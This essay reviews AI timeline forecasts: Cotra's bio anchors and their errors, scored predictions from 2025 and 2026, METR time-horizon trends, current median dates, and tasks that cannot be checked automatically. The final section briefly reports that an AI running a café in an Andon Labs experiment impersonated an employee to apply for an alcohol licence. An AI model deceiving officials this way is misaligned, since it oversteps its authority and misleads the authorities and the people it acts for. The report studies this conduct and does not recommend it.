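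Yudkowsky argued that comparing computers with the brain gives no information about when human-level AI will arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He thought they would use calculations just as differently. In his view, the date depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Of these, only the available compute has a usable graph. He also noted that Cotra's chosen median of 2050 was thirty years away, and that the writer Charles Platt had long ago observed that forecasts always put AI thirty years away.

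I think Yudkowsky was about half right. Cotra had good reason to track compute, because adding it has improved AI systems by fairly predictable amounts since 2020, and supplying more watts alone would not have. But that pattern doesn't show how much compute human-level AI requires, and comparisons with the brain have not helped much with this so far. Effective compute passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025, and no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution followed.

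Yudkowsky was also right about the direction of the error. Researchers look for methods that need less compute, so he expected any estimate based on current methods to overstate the compute required. As a check, he calculated that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress would have let someone match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with only pre-transformer methods and about twice the compute. He did not believe this, and Gundlach and colleagues later estimated that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at 2017 scale, which suggests he was right.

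### What went wrong in Cotra's inputs

Scott Alexander's February 2026 review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, traces most of the error to underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra's report and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year over this period, but it grew 10.7-fold a year in Epoch AI's data. Both reports came close on spending and chip prices, but they expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the true figure was about three times. On a logarithmic scale, this gap accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall.

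Cotra relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, then assumed somewhat slower progress than it found. She said she had spent less time on this input to her forecast than on any other.

When John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model in 2025, its forecast date moved from the early 2040s to 2030. One bad number does not explain the whole change, since Crox also reduced the model's estimate of how much compute human-level AI needs. He did so because AI could already do a small part of AI research.

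In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested a less flattering explanation. Cotra might have felt social pressure to reach a respectable date, and would then have adjusted some other input if her estimate of algorithmic progress had been right. Alexander replied that she had used the only suitable study that existed. The reader pointed out that in 2022 Cotra had shortened her own timeline through about five changes to the model, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Outsiders can't determine what influenced her, but the exchange is a reason to be wary of any model with many adjustable inputs, including those that now give a date of 2027.

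### Eighteen months of scores

Todd's October 2026 comparison scores forecasts from early 2025 onwards. Several come from the panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel includes AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events).

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
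|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, who was more bullish than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd, again above average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
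| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026, but full checking could take years |

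The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which AI Impacts published in 2026. Todd did badly on the same subject, giving AI only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most. Experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company heads promised in six months took six to 18 months. In March 2025, for example, Amodei said AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Anthropic put AI's share of its own code at more than 80 per cent in May 2026, 14 months later.

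The same pattern had appeared earlier, in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9 per cent.

Todd blames his errors on two habits. He had set many forecasts halfway between the slower progress before 2024 and the faster progress afterwards, but the faster trend continued. He had also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, when a model that goes from 2 to 4 per cent has doubled its score and may next double it again to 8.

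*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has done unusually well. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027. By the group's own grading, which Todd cites, events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described. The scenario has AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70 to 90 per cent of that pace, this would happen between mid-2027 and about the start of 2028. Revenue has exceeded the forecast. The scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

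But only the ordinary part of the scenario has been easy to grade. The scenario's date depends on AI research speeding up enormously once AI does most of the work, and that has not happened yet.

The 18-month scores are also weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests, because most of the answers depended on whether one fast trend would last. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 gave the trend an even chance of lasting and put all her forecasts in the middle. They would all be too slow if it lasted and too fast if it faded, so six misses would be little more informative than one. Someone who always expects rapid progress would have scored well in this period without understanding its causes.

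The sceptics were also right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected the same.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of AI's ability to complete whole tasks. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, using tasks from software, cybersecurity and machine learning. In METR's January 2026 table, it rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out two and a half years later. METR has since reduced its recent values by up to 20 per cent. In spring 2026 it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

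The horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since, according to 80,000 Hours. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, puts the recent doubling time at three months. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 11-fold with a seven-month doubling time, 64-fold with a four-month one and 256-fold with a three-month one.

Schubert thinks this trend and revenue together are better evidence than Cotra's anchors because they measure what AI does and don't depend on an analogy with the brain. He concludes that people who expect very long timelines now have the burden of proof.

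METR's measurements have known weaknesses, but correcting for some of them would hardly change a forecast. The people who do the tasks have never seen the code before, and 80,000 Hours suggests that an employee who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. That would cut a 16-hour horizon to 1.6 hours, a difference AI would make up in 13 months at four months per doubling. Requiring success 80 per cent of the time instead of half the time adds roughly another ten months.

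An average success rate also hides tasks that AI never completes. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 50 per cent success rate always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. An employer could let it retry the tasks it sometimes completes, but would still need people for the ones it always fails.

The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can usually check, and AI companies can most easily train their models on tasks like these. If AI improves more slowly at other work, no fixed correction will turn METR's trend into a date for human-level AI.

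In the comments on Schubert's essay, Yarrow Bouchard cites the writer Nathan Witkin, who thinks the chart contains too many errors to change anyone's mind. That seems too harsh, since another commenter points to groups that found a doubling time of about four months with different tasks and people. Bouchard's better objection is that nobody should extend a trend without knowing its cause, and she recalls a joke chart in *The Economist* that predicted when razors would have 14 blades. The growth in the time horizon does have plausible causes, chiefly more compute and more training on tasks with checkable answers. We should therefore trust the trend for tasks of that kind, as long as companies can keep increasing both.

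### Where forecasts stand now

| Forecast | What it counts as human level | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | One system that passes several tests, including a conversation test and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | A harder set of tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (spring 2026) | AI that beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
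| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (spring 2026) | The same | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts (2023 survey) | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts (2023 survey) | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2116 |

The forecasts differ partly because they define human-level AI differently. A system could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be unable to replace a good lawyer. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 concerns only AI research, so it does not directly contradict the panel's date of 2050.

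The experts on the panel are also less confident than the 2050 date suggests. Their median estimate of the chance that AI of this kind arrives before 2100 is 80 per cent, and half of that is only a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

All these dates can move quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that the AI Impacts date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. They add that the field has almost no resolved forecasts for testing anyone's long-term accuracy.

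The panel has recently underestimated the speed of AI progress, but correcting its date of 2050 by the size of that error assumes that AI will learn everything else a professional does as easily as it learned mathematics. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 97 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030. It reached 94 per cent about a year later, roughly five times as fast. Applying the same ratio to the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 gives a date of about 2031.

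### Work that nobody can mark automatically

The strongest argument for long timelines now concerns that assumption. AI companies improve their models fastest when a computer can check the answer, as it can with code and much of mathematics. But much professional work gives slow and ambiguous feedback. A manager may wait a year to find out whether a decision was good, and even then may not know why.

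Results from tests of such work look much weaker than those in METR's chart. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, has put AI systems in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. According to 80,000 Hours, the café's AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that cannot cook them and impersonated an employee to apply for an alcohol licence. Within two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. On AA-Briefcase, a test that simulates a month of office work, the best model in mid-2026 met every requirement in only about 3 per cent of tasks.

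These are small experiments, and many cafés run by people fail too. The AI managers have also improved, from failing completely to running a business badly. Nobody has measured whether AI's ability at this kind of work is catching up with its coding ability or falling further behind. Suppose AI can now reliably handle half an hour of this work and needs to handle a working year. The length of work it can handle would have to double about 12 times. At METR's recent pace, that would take four years. If each doubling took a year, it would take until about 2038, and longer if growth in compute slows around 2030, as Wiblin expects.

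Similar arguments made in 2025 have fared poorly. That autumn, several prominent researchers said AI agents could not do substantial jobs until someone found a way for them to keep learning after training. Nobody had announced such a discovery by December, but more training of the usual kind had been enough for programmers to hand whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5. Those projects were software, so they do not show whether the same training will produce a good manager. That depends on how far skills learned on tasks with checkable results carry over to other work. AI companies may know the answer from their own experiments, but they have not published it.
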